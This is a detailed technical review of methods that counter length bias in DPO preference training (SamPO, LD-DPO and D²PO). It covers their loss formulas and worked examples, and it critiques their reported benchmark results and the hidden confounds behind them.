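Apart from SamPO's noise, the last three rows differ only in scale. Lu and colleagues nevertheless prefer sampling because, they argue, averaging loses the variance among tokens. It is hard to see what sampling preserves, since both methods reduce each response to a single number and both still let the gradient reach individual tokens. The draw ignores content, so the chosen response's token with a log-ratio of 0.4 is no more likely to be sampled than its token at 0. Sampling turns the variation among tokens into variation between draws, which carries no information about which tokens made the response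 better.

Lu and colleagues' experimental evidence for sampling is a comparison on Tulu2-13B-SFT, where SamPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.60% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO-SANorm reached 14.53%. But the two methods also differ in scale. For responses of 300 and 100 tokens, DPO-SANorm's margin is twice SamPO's expected margin, which amounts to doubling β for that pair. The DPO-SANorm model's answers (283 tokens) were closer in length to the starting model's (262) than SamPO's were (339), as one would expect with a larger β. Giving every token of the longer response the fixed weight T_m / T would have isolated the effect of the random draw, but they didn't include that control.

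*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) added SamPO's sampling to both DPO and SimPO, using Mistral-7B-Base. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9% to 22.4% with DPO, but went from 20.0% to 19.6% with SimPO, whose totals are already equal. These results are consistent with the benefit coming from equal totals and the randomness contributing little.

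### Results on UltraFeedback

For their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback: Tulu2-13B-SFT, which they had also used for the length-split experiment, and Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively on preferences, including with DPO. Most methods ran for three epochs with β = 0.1. SimPO ran for one epoch with β = 2.5, because a small β and three epochs made it collapse. The iterative variants update the reference model during training instead of keeping it frozen. The paper's results label R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it doesn't average over tokens.

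In the table, accuracy is the mean score on the previous section's five tests with definite answers. The other columns come from AlpacaEval 2, with length in tokens.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT, untrained | 49.69 | 5.09 | 9.99 | 262 |
| DPO | 52.80 | 10.66 | 15.02 | 372 |
| R-DPO | 52.57 | 7.47 | 13.40 | 250 |
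| SimPO | 50.52 | 5.21 | 7.84 | 336 |
| DPO-SANorm | 52.40 | 9.21 | 14.53 | 283 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 11.77 | 17.60 | 339 |
| Iterative DPO | 52.92 | 12.17 | 14.24 | 400 |
| Iterative SamPO | 53.36 | 14.58 | 17.52 | 347 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 61.09 | 22.57 | 22.92 | 421 |
| DPO | 62.76 | 23.34 | 23.20 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 61.82 | 24.04 | 27.44 | 377 |
| SimPO | 64.06 | 26.82 | 31.29 | 375 |
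| SamPO | 64.18 | 28.97 | 32.01 | 375 |
| Iterative DPO | 62.60 | 23.92 | 25.50 | 403 |
| Iterative SamPO | 65.55 | 30.68 | 35.14 | 377 |

SamPO's results look best on Llama. Its length-controlled win rate is 8.8 points above DPO's, and its answers are 11% shorter. The raw win rate also rose. But DPO had hardly changed this model, moving its win rate by no more than a point and its answer length by no more than a token, so SamPO was not undoing wordiness that DPO had introduced. SimPO came within a point of SamPO with answers of the same length, so there is little sign that sampling beats averaging on this model.

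Tulu2 is a better test of wordiness because DPO lengthened its answers by 110 tokens. If unequal sums were the main cause, equalizing the totals should remove most of this growth. SamPO removed only 30% of it, lengthening the answers by 77 tokens, but DPO-SANorm, which also equalizes the totals, removed about four fifths. The length of the answers evidently depends on the scale of the margin as well as on the balance between the responses, so neither figure measures how much of the growth comes from the loss and how much from the data.

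With Tulu2, SamPO's average accuracy across five tests was only 0.19 points higher than DPO's. SamPO scored higher on IFEval and TruthfulQA but lower on the other three tests, including by 1.9 points on school mathematics. With Llama, the average gain was 1.4 points, about three quarters of it from IFEval.

SimPO did poorly on Tulu2, where its GSM8K score fell from 40.56 to 29.57, but this may be due more to its settings than to averaging. Lu and colleagues also evaluated the Llama model that SimPO's developers had trained on an augmented version of UltraFeedback and released. Its length-controlled win rate was 43.42%, well above Iterative SamPO's, though its average accuracy was 60.53, slightly below the untrained model's. The 12-point gap between the two SimPO models is larger than the gap between SamPO and DPO.

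The improvement of up to 12% over DPO in the paper's abstract matches the gap on Llama between Iterative SamPO (35.14%) and ordinary DPO (23.20%). Updating the reference model also helps DPO, so the gap between the iterative versions of both methods is smaller, at 9.6 points. The comparison in the poster by Lu and colleagues favors SamPO even more, because on each of eight tests the "SamPO" bar shows the better score from the ordinary and iterative versions, next to a bar for ordinary DPO.

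### Sensitivity to the random seed and to β

Because SamPO depends on random draws, Lu and colleagues trained Iterative SamPO on Llama with three random seeds. The length-controlled win rates were 35.14%, 34.41% and 34.01%, and the average lengths ranged from 372 to 378 tokens. These differences are small compared with the gap between SamPO and DPO on this model. They did not repeat runs for DPO or for Tulu2, where the gap is only 2.6 points.

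The choice of β mattered much more. These are the results for ordinary SamPO after one epoch on Llama:

| β | Accuracy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.63 | 24.81 | 33.12 | 317 |
| 0.05 | 61.91 | 27.55 | 29.99 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 61.94 | 27.88 | 29.06 | 420 |
| 0.3 | 61.19 | 28.22 | 28.46 | 422 |
| 0.5 | 61.41 | 26.71 | 26.71 | 424 |

The lengths fit the usual interpretation of β, in which a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point of 421 tokens, although Lu and colleagues describe a larger β as more intense training. At β = 0.1, the setting of the main experiment, one epoch of SamPO left the length unchanged, yet its length-controlled win rate was almost 6 points higher than DPO's after three epochs. Much of SamPO's advantage on Llama therefore does not come from shorter answers.

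The source of the gain is less clear. Changing β alone moved the length-controlled win rate by 6.4 points, nearly as much as switching from DPO to SamPO. Without results for plain DPO over a similar range of β values, we can't tell how much of the gain DPO could have achieved with a smaller β.

### Dialogues and summaries

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets that the original DPO paper had used: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small model with no instruction training, on the chosen responses for one epoch, then ran one epoch of preference training. GPT-4 compared each model's output with that of the fine-tuned starting model on 256 prompts. These win rates are not corrected for length.

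| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | Length | TL;DR win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.49 | 250 | 60.98 | 54 |
| R-DPO | 68.95 | 246 | 58.13 | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.91 | 15 | 33.33 | 32 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 86.12 | 41 | 45.68 | 41 |
| SamPO | 82.80 | 113 | 65.71 | 70 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.46 | 254 | 73.58 | 67 |
| Iterative SamPO | 79.05 | 138 | 73.58 | 50 |

On the dialogues, SamPO cut the average answer to less than half of DPO's length and won more often. DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens against a limit of 256, which suggests that most of them ran on until they were cut off. SamPO seems to have prevented that failure, which is more serious than ordinary wordiness. The win rates are harder to trust. SimPO won 79% of its comparisons with answers averaging 15 tokens, some as brief as "Sure!", and Lu and colleagues suspect that forcing GPT-4 to choose between two answers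 favored oversimplified replies. A simple combination of DPO and continued supervised training on the chosen responses did better than SamPO, with answers about a third as long.

SamPO's summaries, by contrast, were 29% longer than DPO's and the longest of all nine methods compared, a result that Lu and colleagues don't discuss. SamPO's win rate was also 4.7 points higher than DPO's, but with 256 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and the judge may have favored the extra length. Iterative SamPO wrote shorter summaries than DPO and won 73.58% of the time. Iterative DPO had the same win rate, so the improvement came from updating the reference model, and down-sampling only made the summaries shorter.

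### Human ratings of a 72-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment trained a fine-tuned model based on Qwen1.5-72B for one epoch on about 480,000 preference pairs. Thirty annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree, marked answers as acceptable or incorrect on 500 to 1,000 difficult examples in each of three categories. Several annotators labeled each example.

| Share of acceptable answers (%) | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
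|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.25 | 69.52 | 59.12 | 69.96 |
| DPO | 85.33 | 73.25 | 57.41 | 72.00 |
| SamPO | 87.50 | 83.57 | 63.61 | 78.23 |

The 10-point lead over DPO in logical reasoning is far too large to be chance given the number of examples, but the two-point lead in reading comprehension could easily be chance. These human ratings are the strongest evidence that SamPO can improve answers in ways that people notice, and they avoid the quirks of a judge model. They are weaker evidence about length bias, since Lu and colleagues give no answer lengths for these models. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a yes-or-no rating is a crude measure of quality. The gain in reasoning also doesn't match their smaller experiments, where SamPO raised the GSM8K score by one point on Llama and lowered it on Tulu2.

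### Choosing the largest log-ratios instead

Because some tokens may matter more than others, Lu and colleagues also tried SamPO-TopK, a variant that keeps the T_m tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of a random sample. With Tulu2, its length-controlled win rate was 14.34%, close to DPO's 15.02% but below random sampling's 17.60%, and its average accuracy was slightly lower than that of both DPO and random sampling.

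The variant has a flaw that random sampling avoids, so this result doesn't show that choosing tokens by importance fails. The variant counts every token of the shorter response but drops the lowest log-ratios of the longer one. In the worked pair, the four largest chosen log-ratios sum to 0.8, which gives a margin of 0.06, closer to DPO's 0.07 than to SamPO's average of 0.04. If the six-token response were the rejected one, the same selection would push the margin too far down, to −0.06. A longer response has more tokens to pick from, so its score rises with length even though both sums have the same number of terms. A fair test of importance would have to choose tokens in both responses by a rule that doesn't favor the longer one for having more tokens.

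## Down-weighting the end of the longer response: LD-DPO

SamPO treats all the tokens of the longer response alike, whereas LD-DPO weights them by position. Tokens up to the length of the shorter response keep a weight of 1, and each token after that gets a weight α, which the developer sets between 0 and 1. All tokens in the shorter response keep a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues justify this with the argument about likelihood derivatives that was shown earlier to fail, but the method may still work for other reasons.

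### The modified likelihood

If the longer response has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, and the shared length is T_m, LD-DPO replaces the product of those probabilities with

π̂(y | x) = ( p₁ · … · p_{T_m} ) · ( p_{T_m+1} · … · p_T )^α

Raising a probability to the power α multiplies its logarithm by α, so α is simply the token weight of the tail. At α = 1 the exponent does nothing and the method is plain DPO. At α = 0 the second bracket becomes 1, and the longer response counts as if someone had cut it off at the shared length. Any value in between gives a blend of the two:

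log π̂(y | x) = α · log π(whole response | x) + (1 − α) · log π(first T_m tokens | x)

The total weight of the longer response is T_m + α (T − T_m). With responses of 300 and 100 tokens and α = 0.5, the totals are 200 and 100, so LD-DPO halves the gap that plain DPO leaves. Only α = 0 gives both responses the same total, as SamPO does.

In the worked pair, the chosen response has log-ratios of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 within the shared length and 0.1 and 0.1 in its tail. The rejected response's log-ratios sum to 0.2. The margins below are computed with β = 0.1, assuming that LD-DPO modifies the likelihoods of both the trained model and the reference model.

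| α | Weights of the chosen tokens | Total weights | Chosen sum | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Lowering α reduces the total weight on the longer response's tokens and also shifts the allocation away from its tail. Giving all six chosen tokens a weight of 5/6 would also make the total 5, but the margin would be 0.055 rather than 0.06. Liu and colleagues did not train a model with even weights like these, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it matters that the reduction falls on the tail.

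### Does the reference model change too?

The margin compares the trained model with the reference model, so an implementer has to decide whether to apply the weight α to both or only to the trained model. The LD-DPO paper defines π̂ only for the trained model and never writes out the complete loss, so it could be read either way.

Whether α applies to both models or only to the trained model makes a large difference from the first training step. If it applies to both, each tail token contributes α times its log-ratio, and every margin starts at zero, as in plain DPO. If it applies only to the trained model, each tail token contributes α log π − log π₀. The two models are identical at the start, so this initially equals −(1 − α) log π₀. Log-probabilities are negative, so each tail token adds a positive amount.

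Take a tail of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 61%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the longer response starts with an extra reward of 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5. If the longer response is the chosen one, the margin starts at 2.5 and the update strength σ(−Δ) is about 0.08. If it is the rejected one, the margin starts at −2.5 and the strength is about 0.92. The model would learn 12 times as strongly from the second pair, before it had learned anything about either. The same tail gives these starting values at other settings of α:

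| α | Extra reward of the longer response | σ(−Δ) if it was chosen | σ(−Δ) if it was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The token gradients inside the update are the same either way, and only the strengths differ. But strengths this uneven amount to a length penalty, because the training signal would come mostly from pairs in which the shorter response is preferred. R-DPO imposes such a penalty on purpose with an explicit length term, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05 per token when they ran it for comparison. In the example above, LD-DPO's unintended penalty is 0.025 per tail token.

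The most accessible implementation of LD-DPO is in TRL, an open-source training library, as an option called ld_alpha that is off by default. The library's manual page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, describes the option as weighting the log-probabilities of the "verbose" tokens. Its value must be between 0 and 1, where 1 applies no weighting and 0 masks the tokens beyond the shared length. Neither the manual page nor the LD-DPO paper specifies whether the reference model's log-probabilities get the same weight.

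Anyone using the option can tell from the loss on the first batch whether α applies to both models or only to the trained one. If it applies to both, the loss is 0.693 whatever the lengths. If it applies only to the trained model, pairs like the ones above start with a loss of 0.08 when the chosen response is longer and 2.58 when the rejected one is, and a batch with equal numbers of each averages 1.33.

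### Results on six models

Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on three model families: Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. For each family, they used the developer's chat-tuned model and a base model that they fine-tuned themselves on 200,000 conversations. They then trained all six models on UltraFeedback preference data for one epoch with β = 0.1.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, average answer lengths in tokens. The judge was a later version of GPT-4 Turbo than the benchmark normally uses, so these win rates aren't comparable with those in the SamPO experiments. Before any further training, Llama3-8B-Instruct scores 38.28% here and 22.92% in the SamPO experiments.

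| Model | Before preference training | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.56 (220) | 6.70 (266) | 10.37 (208) |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 23.46 (452) | 25.52 (487) | 28.20 (449) |
| Llama3-8B, base | 8.40 (167) | 12.58 (235) | 16.82 (144) |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 38.28 (326) | 40.21 (393) | 44.00 (308) |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 7.62 (173) | 10.20 (204) | 12.14 (155) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 34.09 (373) | 35.63 (437) | 40.88 (356) |

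LD-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO on all six models, by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 40.21% to 44.00% and the average answer shrank from 393 tokens to 308. MT-Bench scores also rose on every model, but only by 0.07 to 0.24 on a ten-point scale.

Part of this lead comes from how they chose α. They tried ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, and reported the best for each model, apparently judging by the same benchmarks, since they describe no separate validation set. α = 1 is DPO itself, so the best of the ten could hardly have scored below DPO. Most of the rival methods ran at only one setting each. A win rate near 40% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so picking the best of several similar runs could easily add a point or two by chance. It probably couldn't produce gains of four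 or five points, and six results in the same direction are harder to dismiss than one. But the gain of 1.9 points on the Qwen2 base model is weak evidence by itself.

Liu and colleagues also tested the three chat-tuned models on Arena-Hard, which puts shorter answers at a disadvantage. Llama2-13B-Chat scored 10.2% with DPO and 10.1% with LD-DPO, and Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 27.6% and 28.0%. LD-DPO's answers were 9% and 13% shorter, so these near-ties are decent evidence that the missing text added little. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 23.4% with DPO to 31.2% with LD-DPO. R-DPO scored 29.1% on that model, so any method that limits length may achieve much of the gain.

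DPO made answers longer on all six models, whereas LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 3 to 23 tokens shorter than those of the starting model. SimPO and SamPO, which equalize the total weights completely, ended above the starting length on all six. LD-DPO at a middling α equalizes them only partly, so its effect on total weight can't easily explain why it shortened answers more. R-DPO was the only other method that usually ended below the starting length, doing so on five of the six models. We would expect this pattern if LD-DPO had left the reference model unmodified and so contained a length penalty, as R-DPO does.

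### Varying α, and treating one response at a time

In the first of two further experiments on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0 with β fixed at 0.1. The answers became much shorter as α fell from 1 to 0.5, and only slightly shorter after that. Both the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the MT-Bench score rose until α reached 0.5, then fell.

In their interpretation, α = 0.5 is low enough to remove the preference for verbosity, and anything lower starts to remove real human preferences that the tail conveys. This is plausible, but the formula gives no particular reason to stop at 0.5. If α applies to both models, the margin for a given set of log-ratios changes linearly from plain DPO to truncation. If α applies only to the trained model, the update strengths in the earlier table change quickly down to α = 0.5 and barely at all below it, much like the lengths. Performance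 might then fall at low α because training has almost stopped using pairs with a longer chosen response, rather than because the tail held something valuable.

The second experiment applied α to only the chosen or only the rejected response. The "chosen only" version down-weights the tail of a longer chosen response but leaves a longer rejected response at full weight. The "rejected only" version does the reverse.

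| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Length | MT-Bench | Length | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.21 | 393 | 7.61 | 323 | 27.6 | 560 |
| Chosen only | 43.39 | 352 | 7.67 | 302 | 27.2 | 526 |
| Rejected only | 42.23 | 351 | 7.62 | 283 | 27.9 | 523 |
| LD-DPO | 44.00 | 308 | 7.74 | 247 | 28.0 | 485 |

Each version shortened the AlpacaEval 2 answers by about 40 tokens, and the full method shortened them by 85, so the two effects are roughly additive. The last three rows differ too little in quality to be ranked. Liu and colleagues conclude that both sides need down-weighting, which the lengths support better than the win rates do.

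Training on the ordinary tokens in a chosen response makes the model less likely to stop, so down-weighting the end of that response should shorten the model's answers. Ordinary tokens in a rejected response have the opposite effect, so down-weighting the end of that response should, if anything, lengthen answers. In the experiment, however, down-weighting the end of the rejected response shortened answers by 42 tokens.

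An unmodified reference model would explain this. In the earlier example, it would raise the update strength for a pair with a longer rejected response from 0.50 to 0.92. The push on the tail hardly changes, since 0.92 × 0.5 is 0.46, but the push toward the short chosen response, including the token that ends it, nearly doubles. If α applies to both models, another explanation is possible. A rejected tail usually loses probability during training, which widens the margin. With less weight on that tail, the margin grows more slowly and the pair keeps producing strong updates for longer. It is doubtful that this effect could account for 40 tokens in a single epoch.

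Liu and colleagues report no run that tests either explanation, and the evidence that they left the reference model unmodified is indirect. Training the same model once with each version of the loss would show how much of LD-DPO's effect comes from the tail weights and how much from the hidden length penalty.

### Position as a stand-in for verbosity

LD-DPO cannot distinguish padding from substance in the tail, so a filler phrase and a decisive correction there lose the same share of their weight. The paper splits each tail token's probability p into p^α and p^(1−α), labels the first factor "other preferences" and the second "verbosity preference", and drops the second. The split is algebraically valid for any number, but the labels are an assumption.

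The assumption that most of the text beyond the shared length is optional fits responses that give the answer first and elaborate afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what language people speak in Argentina. The DPO model answers in 209 tokens, naming Spanish in the first sentence and later listing Italian, German, English and several indigenous languages. The LD-DPO model answers in 72 tokens.

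In reasoning problems, by contrast, the answer often comes at the end. Another example lists facts, including that Anne is cold and that cold people are furry, and asks whether Anne is furry. The DPO model correctly infers in its first step that she is, but then works through the irrelevant facts and concludes, 231 tokens in, that the answer "cannot be determined". The LD-DPO model answers correctly in 43 tokens. Liu and colleagues present this as a case of verbosity harming reasoning, and it is a good example. But if these two answers became a training pair with the short one chosen, LD-DPO would give full weight to the first 43 tokens of the rejected answer, which contain the correct inference. It would give the wrong conclusion only half weight at α = 0.5 and none at α = 0.

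Whether a token belongs to the tail also depends on the other response. A 250-token answer has a 150-token tail when paired with a 100-token answer, but no tail when paired with a 400-token answer. Verbosity within the shared length, such as a long preamble, keeps its full weight.

The tail always contains the longer response's end-of-text token, while the shorter response's end token always counts in full, as in SamPO. If the shorter response was rejected, truncation at α = 0 teaches the model not to stop where that response ended, without teaching it where to stop instead. This could in principle make answers run on, but it evidently didn't for Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose answers kept getting slightly shorter as α fell to 0.

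Down-weighting the tail did little harm on tests with definite answers, and may have helped. On GSM8K, LD-DPO scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than DPO on the Llama3 and Qwen2 models and 0.3 to 0.6 points lower on the two Llama2 models. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles like the one about Anne, it beat DPO on all six models, by up to 3 points. Across eight such tests, its average lead over DPO was between 0.06 and 0.89 points, which is too small to support Liu and colleagues' claim that LD-DPO significantly improves reasoning. On the Llama3 base model, its ProofWriter score of 51.39 was above DPO's 48.89 but below the 52.75 that the model had before preference training, so there LD-DPO reduced the loss from preference training rather than adding an ability. These tests also use models trained on general-purpose data at moderate values of α, so they don't show what would happen with training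 data made up of long derivations, where the tail is most likely to hold the answer.

### The length sensitivity coefficient

The best α was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for each corresponding base model. Liu and colleagues define a "length sensitivity coefficient" γ as 1 minus the best α, which gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three chat-tuned models. They conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length, because such models pick up more of the genuine preferences in a text and need less correction.

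The coefficient records which setting scored best on the benchmarks, so despite its name, it doesn't directly measure how strongly a model's answers respond to DPO. The increases in answer length follow a different order from the coefficients. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO lengthened the answers of Llama2-13B-Chat, the most sensitive of the three according to its coefficient, by only 8%, compared with 21% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Within each family, the pattern is closer to what Liu and colleagues expect. The base models have higher γ, and their answers lengthened more, by 21%, 41% and 18% respectively.

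The paper's other evidence is how much the raw log-probabilities change when only tokens within the shared length are counted. The change was larger for Llama2-13B-Chat than for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but by only 7% when the chosen response was longer and 2% when the rejected response was longer.

The trend across families is based on three models. The best α for Llama3 and Qwen2 differs by only one step on the grid, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether it stays the same. Which of the two is more capable depends on the test, since Qwen2-7B-Instruct starts ahead on MT-Bench and Llama3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The three families also differ in their tokenizers and in how much preference training their developers had done, and either difference could shift the best α. Training several sizes of one model family on the same data with several seeds would be a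 much better test of whether capability matters.

Even a reliable γ would depend on the whole training setup, not just the model. Changing β alters how strongly a given tail weight α affects the margin, and Liu and colleagues, who kept β at 0.1 throughout, encourage others to vary α and β together. The coefficient γ also helps little in choosing α for a new model, because it can only be found by training at many values of α and seeing which works best.

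## Weights that decline with position: D²PO

D²PO, short for temporal decay DPO, gives each token a weight that falls steadily with its position in the response. Unlike in LD-DPO, the weight doesn't depend on where the other response ends. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed D²PO in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* because they believe early tokens matter most in preference training. They also present it as a remedy for length bias.

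### The weights and their totals

With positions counted from t = 0, the token at position t gets the weight γ^t in both responses:

Δ = β · ( Σₜ γ^t q⁺ₜ − Σₜ γ^t q⁻ₜ )

Here γ is a decay rate slightly below 1, unrelated to SimPO's target margin or LD-DPO's length sensitivity coefficient. Setting γ = 1 gives plain DPO. The total weight of a response of T tokens is a geometric series:

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

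This total can never exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 50 for γ = 0.98, the value that Shao and colleagues recommend. Two long responses both come close to the cap, so a difference in their lengths hardly affects their totals. Short responses stay well below it. In each row of this table, one response is 1.5 times as long as the other:

| Lengths | Total weights at γ = 0.98 | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|
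| 20 and 30 | 16.6 and 22.7 | 1.37 |
| 100 and 150 | 43.4 and 47.6 | 1.10 |
| 200 and 300 | 49.1 and 49.9 | 1.02 |

The worked pair is so short that it needs a faster decay to show any effect. At γ = 0.9, the six weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. The chosen sum falls from 0.9 to 0.786 and the rejected sum from 0.2 to 0.153, so the margin is 0.063 instead of 0.07. The weights add up to 4.7 over six tokens and 3.4 over four, which is still a ratio of 1.36.

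D²PO changes the allocation of weight across tokens far more than LD-DPO does. At γ = 0.98, the first 35 tokens of a long response hold half of its total weight, and the first 114 hold 90%.

D²PO's decay only limits how much a long response's log-ratios can add to or subtract from the margin; it is not a length penalty. In reinforcement learning, however, discounting can act as one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model gets a single reward at the end of its answer, a γ below 1 makes the same reward worth less in a longer answer.

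### The case for early tokens

Shao and colleagues' main evidence comes from three open models: Llama3-Instruct (8B), Gemma2-Instruct (9B) and Mistral-NeMo-Instruct (12B). They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each model and a version trained with ordinary DPO at each token position, up to about 1,400. In all three models, the divergence was largest at the start of the response and gradually declined. On 1,000 samples, they also found that the models' average token probability rose with position to around 0.9. They reason that early tokens leave more room for improvement, and that a good opening gives the rest of the answer a better foundation.

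The divergence curve shows where DPO changes a model when every token has the same weight, but not that those changes matter most or that concentrating training on them further would help. Later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, so their average divergence would be small even if a few of them were decisive.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They found the same decline in another Llama3-based model, then had the DPO-trained model write only the first part of each answer and the reference model write the rest. For a given divergence from the reference model, these answers earned higher rewards than answers written entirely by a blend of the two models. Much of the benefit of preference training evidently comes from a good opening.

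But their training experiments also suggest a limit to how much of a response can be dropped. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on only the first half of every response, its length-controlled win rate was 25.19%, against 24.90% with full responses. With only the first quarter, it was 21.13%, slightly below the model's 21.45% before DPO. In a response of 305 tokens, the UltraFeedback average, D²PO at γ = 0.98 puts about 79% of its weight on the first quarter.

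Shao and colleagues also derive the loss. In the token-by-token derivation of DPO, the changes in expected future reward cancel only if all tokens count equally. D²PO restores the cancellation by discounting future reward. If V is the expected future reward and rₜ is the reward for token t, then β qₜ = rₜ + γ Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. Multiplying by γ^t and summing over the tokens leaves only the discounted rewards and a starting value that both responses share. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that whoever compared the responses discounted later rewards in the same way. At γ = 0.98, a flaw 200 tokens in would count for less than 2% as much as the same flaw in the first token, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback answers that way.

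A second theoretical result is an upper bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. Write H for the maximum number of tokens, R for the largest reward per token, S for the total weight at length H, and D for the average distance between the two models' token probabilities. The bound is

2R · ( H − S + S² D )

Raising γ raises S, which lowers one part of the bound and raises the other. Shao and colleagues conclude that the best γ lies between 0 and 1, but this gives little help in choosing it. With H = 300 and D = 0.01, the bound is lowest at S = 50 (γ ≈ 0.98), but its value there is 550R, and the shortfall can't exceed 600R in any case.

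### Results against DPO

Shao and colleagues trained the three models on UltraFeedback, once with the original pairs and once with pairs regenerated by the model itself. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the regenerated pairs, with average answer lengths in characters in brackets. D²PO always used β = 0.1.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
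|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.13 (1,971) | 47.23 (1,566) | 47.71 (1,879) |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.60 (1,971) | 53.43 (1,737) | 53.32 (2,081) |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 49.93 (1,937) | 57.05 (1,948) | 57.29 (2,160) |
| D²PO, γ = 0.95 | 51.53 (1,832) | 59.03 (2,034) | 57.85 (2,167) |
| D²PO, γ = 0.97 | 50.52 (1,739) | 59.25 (1,949) | 58.65 (1,969) |
| D²PO, γ = 0.98 | 53.54 (1,705) | 59.71 (1,950) | 62.07 (1,853) |
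| D²PO, γ = 0.99 | 52.97 (1,739) | 57.38 (1,843) | 58.83 (1,816) |
| γ = 1.01 | 38.32 (1,948) | 48.06 (1,592) | 48.06 (1,908) |

The abstract reports gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard. Those gains are for D²PO at γ = 0.98 over DPO at β = 0.1. Against DPO at β = 0.01, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 shrink to 2.7 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, D²PO then leads by 2.1 points on Llama3 and 1.2 on Gemma2 and trails by 1.3 on Mistral-NeMo. On the larger Gemma2 27B, D²PO's AlpacaEval 2 lead drops from 6.9 points to 1.5 when DPO uses the smaller β.

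This matters because D²PO itself lowers the effective β, and by more than one would expect from the formula. Shao and colleagues count positions from the start of the prompt by default, so after a 100-token prompt the first token of the answer has a weight of only 0.13. Every weight in both responses is multiplied by this same 0.13, which for this pair is equivalent to cutting β from 0.1 to 0.013. After a 200-token prompt the equivalent β is 0.0018, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the early updates.

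They also tried counting from the start of the answer, as the derivation implies. The length-controlled win rates for the three models were then 52.3%, 55.3% and 59.3%, all lower than with the default. This version beat DPO at β = 0.01 by about two points on Llama3 and Mistral-NeMo but scored lower than DPO on Gemma2, and it scored lower on Arena-Hard with all three models. Its β was never tuned, so it might do better in a fair comparison. Still, part of the apparent benefit of favoring early tokens comes from a smaller β, and perhaps from giving less weight to pairs with long prompts.

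D²PO's effect on length is inconsistent. At γ = 0.98, its answers were shorter than those of DPO at β = 0.1 on Llama3 and Mistral-NeMo, but 12% longer on Gemma2. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, 10 of the 12 D²PO models with γ below 1 wrote longer answers than the corresponding DPO model. A faster decay makes the totals more equal, but answers were generally longer with it. One possible reason is that a faster decay also means a smaller effective β. Another possible reason is that, at γ = 0.98, the token that ends a 300-token answer has a weight of about 0.002 even without counting the prompt, so the model learns very little from D²PO about when to stop.

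An independent test was less favorable. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added D²PO to DPO on Mistral-7B-Base. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.2 points, to 15.1%, while answers grew from 1,569 to 1,925 characters. In the same comparison, SamPO's gain was more than four times as large, and cutting both responses to their shared length raised the win rate to 24.7%. SamPO and truncation both produced shorter answers than DPO. DPO used β = 0.01 in this test. If D²PO did too, its decay would have weakened an already small signal.

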